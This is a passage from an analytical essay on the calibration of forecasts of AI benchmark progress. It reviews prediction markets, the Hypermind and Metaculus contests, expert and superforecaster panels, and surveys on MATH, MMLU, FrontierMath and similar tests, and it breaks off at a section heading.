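Hypermind capped the standard deviation forecasters could enter, at a level that varied between questions, and restricted the shapes of distribution they could use. Eli Lifland, a participant with a strong general forecasting record, complained that these limits made his and the crowd's forecasts much narrower than they should have been. He later gave a 40% chance that his own 90% interval would have included the MMLU result if there had been no cap.

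The cap explains much less of the miss on MATH, where Lifland had not made his forecast as wide as allowed. He wanted to enter a mixture of several curves to put more probability on high scores, but he thought it about 90% likely that the actual score of 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. He had been more pessimistic about MATH than the crowd.

Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH record for 2026. They used a tool that accepted any distribution. Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given about a 75% chance that the record would still be lower in 2026. The main fault was that their median was too low, since widening the distribution around it would still have left more than half of the probability below 50.3%.

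Another possible excuse is that the prizes were small. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes across the four years, or about $80 for each of the 60 to 70 participants. Most of the money went to the later years, and each 2022 question paid only about $8 per participant. But Samotsvety's forecasters earned a high hourly rate, and their forecast was also far too low.

### The second year

After these results, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and his reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. Hypermind and Metaculus were running questions on the same scores.

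| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Record in July 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind median for June 2023 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus median for June 2023 | 74% | about 83% |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged that Metaculus did slightly better than he did. On Hypermind, the MATH result was within the forecasters' range, but the MMLU result was again far above it. Hypermind's forecasters had less excuse this time, because their questions stayed open until mid-August, a month after Steinhardt published his reasoning.

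Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was too low, and this was visible in advance. Steinhardt calculated in July 2022 that a model combining the strengths of two existing ones would score 74.2%, which was more than Hypermind's median for the following June. The record had risen by 17.7 points in the previous year, but the median allowed for a rise of only 5 more. One participant suspected that Hypermind's chart of current scores had pulled uninformed forecasters' guesses down. He also wondered whether some of the forecasts were a year old and had never been updated.

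Steinhardt approached his own MATH forecast in several ways. Continuing the past rate of 2.9 points a month gave 85%, and assuming that progress would slow to 60% of that rate gave 71%. He also listed improvements that researchers could easily make, such as training on more mathematical text, and found a total gain of 14 points easy to imagine. Finally, he counted six leading language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. After also allowing for work aimed at mathematics, he put the chance of no significant progress on MATH at about 12%. His distribution therefore had the lower hump that the 2022 forecasts had needed.

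His good result on MATH depended partly on the question's rules. The paper that set the record of 69.6% also described a method that added about 10 points, but the higher score didn't count because the method used training data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, the result would have been near 80%, above his median instead of below it.

The second year is weak evidence that forecasters learned to give wider ranges. Metaculus and Hypermind have different users, so Metaculus's success does not show that Hypermind's forecasters improved, and Hypermind made the same error again on MMLU. The clearest change was that the successful forecasts were centred on a larger gain. Metaculus's median forecast was for a gain of 24 points on MATH in a year, whereas Hypermind's 2021 forecast was for 6.

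The MATH score rose by 0.8 in log-odds that year, compared with 2.6 the year before, so it also hardly tested the upper tail of anyone's forecast. Two results near the middle of a distribution are weak evidence about its width. If a forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 74% of results, two independent results will still both fall inside them 55% of the time.

Of the six Hypermind forecasts that Steinhardt reviewed over the two years, three had results outside the 90% interval, all on the high side. If the forecasts were calibrated and independent, three or more of the six would miss only 1.6% of the time. If the intervals were too narrow but correctly centred, three misses would all be high about one time in eight. Their direction is therefore modest evidence that the forecasts were centred too low, and the 74.2% that Steinhardt calculated in advance is stronger evidence.

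He does not appear to have published a review of the last two years. But the contest's original forecast for MATH in June 2025 ranged only from about 40% to 60%, and by then a model had scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the benchmark.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

A larger set of forecasts comes from a tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Open Philanthropy also gave Hypermind a contract worth $121,124 to collaborate on it. The questions covered benchmarks, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Their target dates ranged from six months to more than six years ahead.

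Prieto analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Besides the opposite biases that made the pooled outcome percentiles look flat, he found that the forecasts were not very accurate. He used a log score, which compares the probability density a forecast gave the actual result with the density from a flat distribution over the whole allowed range. Each additional point means twice the density. The average was 0.70, so a typical forecast gave the result about 1.6 times the density of a flat distribution. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or 4.5 times the density. About 30% of the tournament forecasts did worse than a flat distribution.

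A member of Metaculus's staff objected that many tournament questions had closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusually early for the site. But within the tournament, Prieto found no relation between the accuracy of forecasts and the time from a question's closing to its answer. Forecasts were also no more accurate on questions with more forecasters.

Forecasts can get low log scores because they are centred in the wrong place or because they are too narrow. Prieto's clearest sign of narrowness is that when progress was slower than the median forecast, the result was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, only one in five of the results below the median would be below the 10th percentile. If all the forecasts were normal distributions, narrowness alone could explain the pattern Prieto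 found only if their standard deviations were at most about 53% of the right size. Location bias alone could explain it only if the forecasts were centred at least 1.1 standard deviations too high.

These low results also mean that the pooled percentiles may have come close to failing the test for flatness. If about half of all the results were below their medians, then more than a quarter were below the 10th percentile, compared with the tenth expected if the percentiles were flat. The excess is more than 15 percentage points, and the test rejects flatness at about 16.

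Both explanations probably apply. Forecasts of computing power and paper counts were too high on average, which is location bias. But Prieto attributes the biggest misses on computing power to a temporary rise in the price of graphics processors, when supply problems after the pandemic coincided with demand from cryptocurrency miners. Forecasters should not have centred their forecasts on that combination, but a wide enough range would have included the effects of some disruption to supply.

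The results that fell below forecasts are weaker evidence about benchmarks, where results tended to be higher than forecast. Some of the tournament's biggest surprises were benchmark scores for text and images. Unlike the MATH result in 2022, none of these scores seemed to depend on a paper published just before the deadline. In 2023 Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks, and he thought forecasters had probably begun to correct for this.

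### Misses on both sides in other Metaculus questions

An earlier review found stronger evidence that forecast ranges were too narrow. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer had become obvious. Sixteen resolved numerical questions had a clear bearing on the speed or safety of AI progress. Eight results pointed to faster or less safe progress than forecast, and the other eight to slower or safer progress. Only two results fell between the forecasts' 25th and 75th percentiles, where calibrated forecasts would put half of them. If the forecasts were calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about 1 in 480.

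A bias in one direction across all sixteen forecasts could not explain such an even split, although opposite biases on different subjects could. Some of the forecasts covered subjects other than benchmark scores, such as the number of supercomputers that pass a speed threshold. Dillon noticed that benchmark results were sometimes low because nobody seemed to have tried to improve the score. Forecasters who extend a trend in the state of the art assume that researchers will keep working on the benchmark.

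The same forecasters did much better on yes-or-no questions. Their Brier score was 0.2027, close to the 0.2032 expected under perfect calibration, so their overconfidence was mainly a problem with numerical ranges. They also expected too much progress on the yes-or-no questions. The median forecasts implied that about 17 of 41 developments would happen by their deadlines, but 11 did. Lowering every forecast in response would have made a forecaster less accurate on MATH a year later.

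In 2023, Metaculus reviewed all its resolved AI questions, including 88 numerical ones. The community's forecast distributions had an average error of 0.096, measured by their distance from the results, compared with 0.172 for a flat distribution, so the forecasts were quite informative. In the discussion that followed, one of the reviewers acknowledged that the worst of the numerical forecasts had been overconfident. Metaculus's own weighted forecast increased this overconfidence because it adjusts the community's forecast to be more confident. The site's older questions also had closed bounds, so forecasters had to give zero probability to any result outside the question writer's limits.

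No later review seems to have tested full forecast distributions on AI benchmarks across Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket or Kalshi, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of single questions. On at least one of these, forecasters may have been too optimistic. The Metaculus forecast for the best score on Humanity's Last Exam before 2026 was 51.9%, with a range of 40.1% to 62.5%, according to a list of related questions beside *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022). The top score recorded by the Center for AI Safety, one of the test's makers, was still only 38.3% in February 2026, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). Scores obtained with tools can be higher, so whether the forecast missed depends on which scores Metaculus accepts.

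### How a jump overtook the answer ranges on FrontierMath

On a prediction market, a share that pays 1 if an event happens and sells for 0.12 implies a probability of about 12%. Markets on benchmark scores usually sell shares in fixed score ranges, so whoever writes the question decides how detailed the forecast can be.

The market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* on Manifold, where people trade mainly with play money, shows how a jump can make a market's answer ranges useless. Its lowest range was 2% to 5%, close to the record before o3, and its highest was 30% to 100%. After o3 scored about 25%, the probability of the highest range reached 89%, so the market no longer showed whether traders expected a score of 32% or 95%.

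Manifold opened a replacement market with finer ranges and planned to do the same whenever AI exceeded expectations, because offering twenty ranges from the start would have spread the available money too thinly. The first market had settled on its top range by the autumn of 2025, after OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini. For calibration, this shows only that the outcome fell somewhere above the 11th percentile of the market's forecast.

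Manifold's replacement market had these prices at one point:

| Range of scores | Price | Price per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 1.8% |
| 40–45% | 12% | 2.4% |
| 45–50% | 15% | 3.0% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 1.4% |
| 65–100% | 38% | 1.1% |

The top range has the highest price only because it is so wide. Per percentage point, traders thought a score of 45% to 50% most likely. Epoch AI reports an official result of 40.7%, which falls between the 15th and 27th percentiles of the distribution implied by these prices. Traders had raised their central estimate too far after o3, but their range was wide enough to include the result. This is only one market, and the date of the prices is uncertain. On Metaculus' version of the question, 22 forecasters came closer, with a last estimate of 42.4%.

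Traders were also betting on how the rules would apply. A score counted only if the AI had cost no more than paying people to do equally well. Near the end of 2024, a trader asked how the market would settle if o3's 25% were the final result. The organisers compared rough costs for o3 and for human mathematicians and estimated that 16% would count. They later raised the estimate to 24% because they now thought a published cost figure referred to the whole test rather than to each problem. This revision moved the answer from the 10–20% range to the 20–30% range.

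### The market on FrontierMath's hardest problems

A market on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, offers a better test of the upper tail. The record was 18.8% in December 2025. Early in 2026, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 13% chance of a record of 80% or more by the end of the year. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro then solved 38% of the problems, but that chance rose only to 16%, including 4% for a score of 90% or more. If probability is spread evenly within each score range, the market's median forecast was then about 68%, with a 90% interval of 41% to 89%.

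By mid-June, traders in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a score of 80% or more a 98.9% chance. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in September. If that score counts when the market settles, it will fall in the range that traders had given a 4% chance.

The interval was fairly wide, at 48 points, and a higher median would have helped. The upper side looks narrower on the log-odds scale, where the top of the interval was 1.3 above the median and the result was 3.1 above it. A single result cannot show how much of the miss came from a low median and how much from a narrow upper side.

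On Manifold's *Will an AI achieve 85% performance*, a market about FrontierMath, one trader argued that a reported error rate of 10% in the problems made a score above 90% almost impossible. Another asked where that figure came from. If traders in the Tier 4 market reasoned the same way, their low price for a score of 90% or more was partly a forecast that the faulty problems would stay in the test. A benchmark's makers can remove this limit by correcting the problems, as Epoch AI did for the lower tiers in June 2026.

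### Why tail prices are hard to interpret

The Tier 4 market had only 33 traders when its price implied a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more. In a market that small, the price can reflect the views of one or two people. One trader wrote at the time that he had probably overreacted to GPT-5.4's results.

Low prices can also be too high for a reason unrelated to forecasting skill. Suppose a range trades at 4% and a trader believes the true chance is 2%. Betting against it costs 0.96 per share and, by her estimate, returns 1 with a probability of 98%. Her expected profit is 0.02, or about 2% on money she may have to leave in the market for most of a year. Few people will bother, so the price can stay too high. If she instead believes the true chance is 10%, buying at 0.04 gives an expected profit of 0.06, or 150%. She then has a strong reason to buy, although in a thin market her own purchases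 will quickly raise the price.

The original FrontierMath market is an example of the first case. Traders still gave a 0.6% chance to a final score between 2% and 5% after o3 had scored at least 8% in the lower of OpenAI's two results. A chart of these prices would show a long lower tail even if no trader expected a score that low. Thin trading is a poor explanation for the low price of the top range on Tier 4, because anyone who spots an underpriced range can gain more by buying it than they could by betting against an overpriced one.

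How a platform divides the scale can also affect the forecast. Good Judgment Open's question on Humanity's Last Exam apparently started with an equal 14.29% on each of seven ranges, the lowest of which covered all scores below 40%. If the top range had been divided into three, an equal split over the resulting nine ranges would have given those high scores a starting probability of about 33% instead of 14%. Active forecasters soon move away from the starting values, but these values may persist on a question with little activity.

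Heavy trading reduces these problems. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had about 2,900 traders and put the chance of a gold medal by the end of the year at 45%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard that month, which was not very surprising given those odds. But a yes-or-no market covers only one threshold, so it doesn't show how likely traders thought a result far beyond it was.

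Cancelling questions can hide errors in the tails of forecasts. In 2026, Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* attracted 143 forecasters and originally included Tier 4 of FrontierMath, but Metaculus annulled that part. Forecasters' scores on this question will therefore leave out one of the year's largest rises. If benchmark makers tend to revise or replace a test after AI systems do unexpectedly well on it, and platforms then annul the questions, forecasters' upper tails will look better calibrated than they were.

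## Panels of experts and superforecasters

The organisers of a panel choose the forecasters and keep each person's answers, whereas prediction markets and crowd platforms are open to anyone, and their prices and medians don't show who believed what. With a panel's answers, an analyst can compare specialists with generalists and separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two such panels with questions about AI benchmarks.

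### The persuasion tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered dangers to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, generalists with top records in earlier forecasting contests. The rest were experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. In an account written with the institute, Hadshar explains that participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

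The tournament had 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of them. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities that experts and superforecasters gave to four AI results. These include a result on QuALITY, a benchmark that tests understanding of long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
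|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants could change their forecasts until 31 October 2022, four months after Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH. They had time to take that jump into account, but most still expected less progress than occurred.

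The institute doesn't explain in its summary how it calculated these percentages. The chance of any exact score is close to zero, so each benchmark figure must cover a range, most naturally the score that AI reached and everything above it. Suppose a participant's 75th percentile for a benchmark was 78% and her 95th percentile was 90%. If the actual score was 84%, halfway between the two, she had given roughly a 15% chance to a score at least that high. The group's figure would be the average or the median of its members' chances. For the olympiad, participants forecast the year of the first gold medal, so the figure would be the chance they gave to 2025 or earlier.

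On this reading, the MATH result fell at the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' distribution, the MMLU result at the 93rd and the QuALITY result at the 80th, all inside the 90% interval (5th to 95th percentile). The same results fell at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the AI experts' distribution. Of the eight forecasts in the table, only the superforecasters' olympiad forecast had a 90% interval that did not contain the result.

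### Low probabilities from wide forecasts

A wide forecast can still give a high score a low probability if its centre is low. If the superforecasters' distribution for MATH was a bell curve, either doubling its standard deviation or raising its centre by two-thirds of the original standard deviation would have increased their 9.3% probability to about 25%. The AI experts may have given higher probabilities than the superforecasters because they expected more progress, were less sure, or both.

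If all the forecasts were bell curves, the superforecasters' forecasts of the four results were too low (or, for the olympiad, too late) by 1.3, 1.5, 0.8 and 2.0 standard deviations, an average of 1.4. The AI experts' were too low by 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 1.4, an average of 0.75. All the errors are in the same direction, as we would expect if the forecasts were centred too low, and within each group they differ from their average by only about half a standard deviation. After correcting for the low centres, these four results don't suggest that the ranges were too narrow.

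If forecasters are well calibrated and their four errors correlate at 0.5, their average error has a standard deviation of √((1 + 3 × 0.5)/4) = 0.79. They would then be too low by an average of 1.4 or more, as the superforecasters were, about 4% of the time. They would be too low by 0.75 or more, as the AI experts were, about 17% of the time. The superforecasters were therefore probably biased low, while the AI experts' record could easily be bad luck. But a single large jump in language models may have raised all four results, which could explain even the superforecasters' errors. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, so these four may overstate how badly the AI forecasts did as a whole.

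Participants also expected slow growth in AI spending and slow improvement in algorithms, which may help to explain why their forecasts were centred low. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with estimates that Epoch AI used in a model of AI timelines. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and experts of all kinds expected 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91.4%. Over eight years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 2.3, and growth of 34% multiplies it by 10. For improvements in algorithms, the superforecasters' range was equivalent to a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, and Epoch AI's to a factor of 1.6 to 4.5. The superforecasters' ranges lie wholly below Epoch AI's, which are also estimates rather than outcomes, and modestly widening the range for spending would not have closed the gap.

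### Hydrogen, carbon capture and unknown bias

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes, 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 600,000 tonnes, 60 times the actual amount.

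These medians do not show how wide the participants' ranges were. They were too pessimistic about language models and too optimistic about hydrogen, which rules out the explanation that panels are cautious about all new technology. The opposite errors also make it harder to distinguish a low centre from a narrow range than the AI forecasts alone suggest, because the participants could not know in 2022 in which direction each forecast was wrong.

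Suppose a forecaster's ranges would be the right width if they were centred correctly, but for each new technology the centre is off by a random amount, with the same standard deviation as her stated uncertainty. Her errors then have a standard deviation √2 times the one she states, and her 90% intervals contain only about 76% of results. For any one technology, her problem is a misplaced centre, or location bias. Across technologies, her ranges are too narrow because they leave out her uncertainty about her own bias. Only a track record in a particular subject would justify shifting the centre instead of widening the range.

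### Simple rules did as well

The individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The overall tie therefore doesn't show that either rule would have predicted MATH scores well, and a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

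Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation of the individual scores. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all the questions. The largest gap between groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, so the AI experts, who gave higher probabilities for these four AI results, were not generally more skilled forecasters. Members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

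### A monthly panel that asks for quartiles

In June 2025 the institute began a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. A paper of the same name (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three rounds, which included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include academic computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Employees of leading AI laboratories were 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered. Reweighting the answers to correct for this, and for age, experience and other traits, did not change the main results.

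For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the panel usually asks for three numbers: the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Each number earns a separate penalty. If a panelist states the value q for percentile p and the result is x, the penalty is

p(x − q) if the result is above q, and (1 − p)(q − x) if it is below.

When a panelist states q as her 75th percentile, the penalty is 0.75 for each point by which the result exceeds q and 0.25 for each point by which it falls short. Raising q by one point reduces the penalty by 0.75 if the result is higher and increases it by 0.25 if the result is lower. These effects balance when she thinks a higher result has a 25% chance, so she minimizes her expected penalty by stating her true 75th percentile. She cannot report whether the remaining quarter of her probability lies just above that value or far beyond it.

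Murphy and colleagues have to fill in this missing part by assumption. For a score between 0% and 100%, they fit a beta distribution to each panelist's three numbers. Its density is proportional to

x^(a−1) (1 − x)^(b−1),

where x is the score as a fraction, and a and b together determine the curve's centre and width. A program looks for the a and b that bring the curve's own quartiles as close as possible to the panelist's, by minimising the sum of the squared differences. For quantities with a limit on one side only, they use a gamma distribution instead.

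They then average the fitted curves into a pooled distribution (a linear pool), with weights that make the sample resemble the experts they set out to survey. They estimate the pooled distribution's percentiles from random samples, and warn in an appendix that the results may be less reliable in the tails.

The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath show how much the estimated chance of a large jump depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. For the end of 2027, the experts' median answers for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 38%, 55% and 70%. A beta distribution fitted to those answers implies about a 1% chance of a score above 94%. A panelist with the same answers would give such a score a 5% chance if she spread her remaining 25% probability evenly over scores from 70% to 100%. If she thought that AI would either stall around 60% or solve nearly everything, she could give it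 almost a 25% chance and still enter the same numbers.

The lower tail has a similar problem. The median answers for the end of 2025 were 23.3%, 31% and 41.3%. A beta distribution fitted to these over the whole scale puts about 15% of its probability below 19%, a score that AI had already reached.

### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

As with the 100 forecasters of the invented benchmark, the variance of the pooled distribution is the average variance within forecasters plus the variance between them. Over all the questions that asked for ranges, 49% of the variance was within forecasters and 51% was between them. For example, experts forecast the share of US working hours in which people would use generative AI in 2030. The pooled distribution had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, with 53% of the variance within forecasters and 47% between them. These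 shares correspond to standard deviations of about 16 and 15 points. The split also changes with the forecast date. For 2025, 65% of the variance was within forecasters.

If 49% of the pooled forecast's variance lies within individual forecasts, a typical panelist's standard deviation is √0.49, or 70%, of the pooled one. She could still be well calibrated, because experts who know different things can disagree without any of them being overconfident. But every panelist sees the same background information and history for a question, and much of the disagreement is probably about how to interpret it. In the extreme case, results would be as scattered as the pooled distribution implies and unrelated to where a panelist centred her forecast. Her 90% intervals would then contain only about 65% of results, assuming normal distributions. This is the best indication in the panel's data that individual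 ranges are too narrow, though it depends on an assumption about why the experts disagree.

### FrontierMath, from the middle half to the far tail

The panel's question covers Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath and relies on Epoch AI's own tests, in which the highest score was 19% when the survey began.

| End of | Median 25th percentile | Median best guess | Median 75th percentile | Middle half of best guesses |
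|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 23.3% | 31% | 41.3% | 27.3–37.5% |
| 2027 | 38.0% | 55% | 70.0% | 41.3–70.0% |
| 2030 | 51.6% | 75% | 93.0% | 60.0–90.0% |

The record at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. That was above the best guesses of more than three-quarters of the experts but below the median of their 75th-percentile estimates. Treating the median answers as one person's forecast puts the result at about the 74th percentile. Murphy and colleagues chart the pooled FrontierMath distribution but don't give its percentiles. A rough reconstruction, which treats both the individual ranges and the spread of best guesses as bell curves, also puts the result near the 74th percentile. Results at least that high should occur about one time in four.

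The next record, 94% in September 2026, was above even the median 75th percentile for the end of 2030. It would lie at about the 99th percentile of the beta distribution fitted to the median answers for 2027, and it came 15 months before the end of that year. The pooled distribution assigns a higher probability to such a score, since a quarter of the experts had a best guess of 70% or more for 2027.

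However, the panel's question may not settle on 94%. Its rules specify the problems as they stood in April 2025, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June 2026 revision corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five. Of the original 300 problems, 128 therefore needed correction or removal. A system that solved all the others and none of these would score 57%, just above the experts' best guess for 2027. The highest possible score is probably above that, because a system could still get a flawed problem right if the recorded answer was correct. The organisers plan to commission a test on the original problems, or to ask at least three outside experts if that is impossible. Depending on how they decide, the same mathematical ability could count as an ordinary result or an extreme one.

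### Forecasts that results overtook within weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 that covered the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark whose problems change over time. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The score used to judge the forecasts can't be lower than that, even if later sets of problems prove harder.

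This was a large miss, but the test was very small, with only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. The leading models had each solved one at the time of the survey, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A system with a one-in-five chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 16% of the time, if its successes were independent. Forecasters needed wide ranges to allow for this chance variation alone. A quarter of the superforecasters did expect much more progress, with best guesses of 60% or more for 2030. The published figures for the experts are medians, so they show that best guesses were low but not how much probability the experts gave to a quick rise.

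The panel's forecasts of time horizons have the same limitation. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, its members forecast the longest task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

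On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected 1.18 doublings by December, and 1.05 of them came within 18 days of the survey's opening. Experts who answered in the survey's last few days could have seen the result. In May the record was still below the experts' median forecast, so that forecast might still have turned out to be right. Without the quartiles, we can't tell what chance the experts gave to a final figure of, say, six hours.

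The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. Good Judgment, the company that recruits superforecasters, discusses these forecasts in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In February 2026 the median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that AI systems had drawn roughly level by July. The results did not show that they were ahead, so these forecasts had not yet failed.

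### Wide ranges in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, the group that counted jumps in past technologies, has also surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. The surveys ask mainly when AI will reach certain milestones, and the forecasts span very wide ranges. In 2023, 2,778 researchers together gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The median wait was therefore six times as long as the wait at the 10th percentile. These figures also depend on curve fitting, because each respondent gives three points and AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them before averaging.

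The medians depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* and when they would be able to do every *occupation*. The median answers were 2047 and 2116, although an occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. People also tend to give later dates when they are given years and asked for probabilities than when they are given probabilities and asked for years. The medians also changed between surveys. The median for every task had been 2060 a year earlier.

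This does not show that AI researchers give wide enough ranges in general. A wide distribution of dates for a distant and loosely defined milestone may partly reflect different readings of the question. A benchmark has an exact definition and a chart of past scores, which may make forecasters overconfident about the next score. Murphy and colleagues note that much of the earlier survey work, including AI Impacts' surveys, paid people regardless of accuracy, so respondents had little reason to think hard about their ranges.

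The institute's own panel likewise gives wide ranges for distant milestones. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel defined this as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming this agreement happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Yet within weeks, AI results passed or nearly reached several of the panel's median forecasts for benchmark scores.

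### The slowdown that experts expected

The clearest fault in the FrontierMath forecasts is that experts expected progress to slow sharply. Between June 2024 and April 2025, the record in Epoch AI's tests rose from 1.03% to 19%, a gain in log-odds of 3.1, or 3.7 a year. The median forecast of 55% at the end of 2027 required a gain of only 0.6 a year, a sixth of the earlier pace, and going from 55% to 75% over the following three years required 0.3 a year. Log-odds exaggerate gains that start near zero, and 1.03% was only about three problems, so some slowing was a reasonable guess, but a sixfold slowing followed by a further halving is a strong prediction.

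The time-horizon forecasts follow the same pattern. The median expert expected 1.18 doublings in the last eight months of 2026. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.23 doublings, so the experts' medians imply up to four years for about as much growth as they expected in those eight months.

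Panelists with low FrontierMath forecasts often argued that progress follows an S-shaped curve, had passed its fastest point and would soon level off. They also cited a shortage of good mathematical training data and doubted that AI companies would keep working on the benchmark. One panelist with a high forecast also assumed an S-shaped curve but expected progress to speed up, because benchmark scores should rise fastest around 50% and the record was only 19%. Another compared FrontierMath with MATH and thought a score of 70% to 80% or more was plausible by 2028.

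The experts' best guesses were too low because most of them expected a slowdown that hadn't come by September 2026. The quartiles don't show whether their upper tails were also too thin. If progress had continued at half its earlier pace, the FrontierMath score would have reached about 97% by the end of 2027. A panelist who gave that outcome a one-in-five chance and otherwise expected a slowdown could have entered the median answers for the quartiles (38%, 55% and 70%), but so could a panelist who thought it practically impossible. To distinguish these two views, the panel would also need to ask for a 95th percentile.

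## One-year surveys and individual forecasts since late 2024

Most of the panel's experts expected progress to slow sharply, but not all forecasters in this period were too cautious. In a volunteer survey that closed about five months before the panel began, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close to the results, with some too high and others too low.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

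AI Digest, a website that publishes AI explainers, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI later compared the median answers with the results.

| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast, in log-odds |
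|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | not a percentage |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +0.6 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −0.5 |

The forecasts for OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified were about equally wrong in log-odds, one too low and the other too high. Even the largest error, on Cybench, was about half the error on MATH in the first year of the Hypermind contest, when the result was 1.9 log-odds above the forecast.

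Part of the Cybench error came from an outdated starting point. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same gain in log-odds from 45%, their median would have been about 71%, which would have cut the error by two-fifths. Some respondents also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skills.

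Some results in the table are less certain than they appear. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so people had forecast scores on a somewhat different test.

### How o3 produced an accurate median

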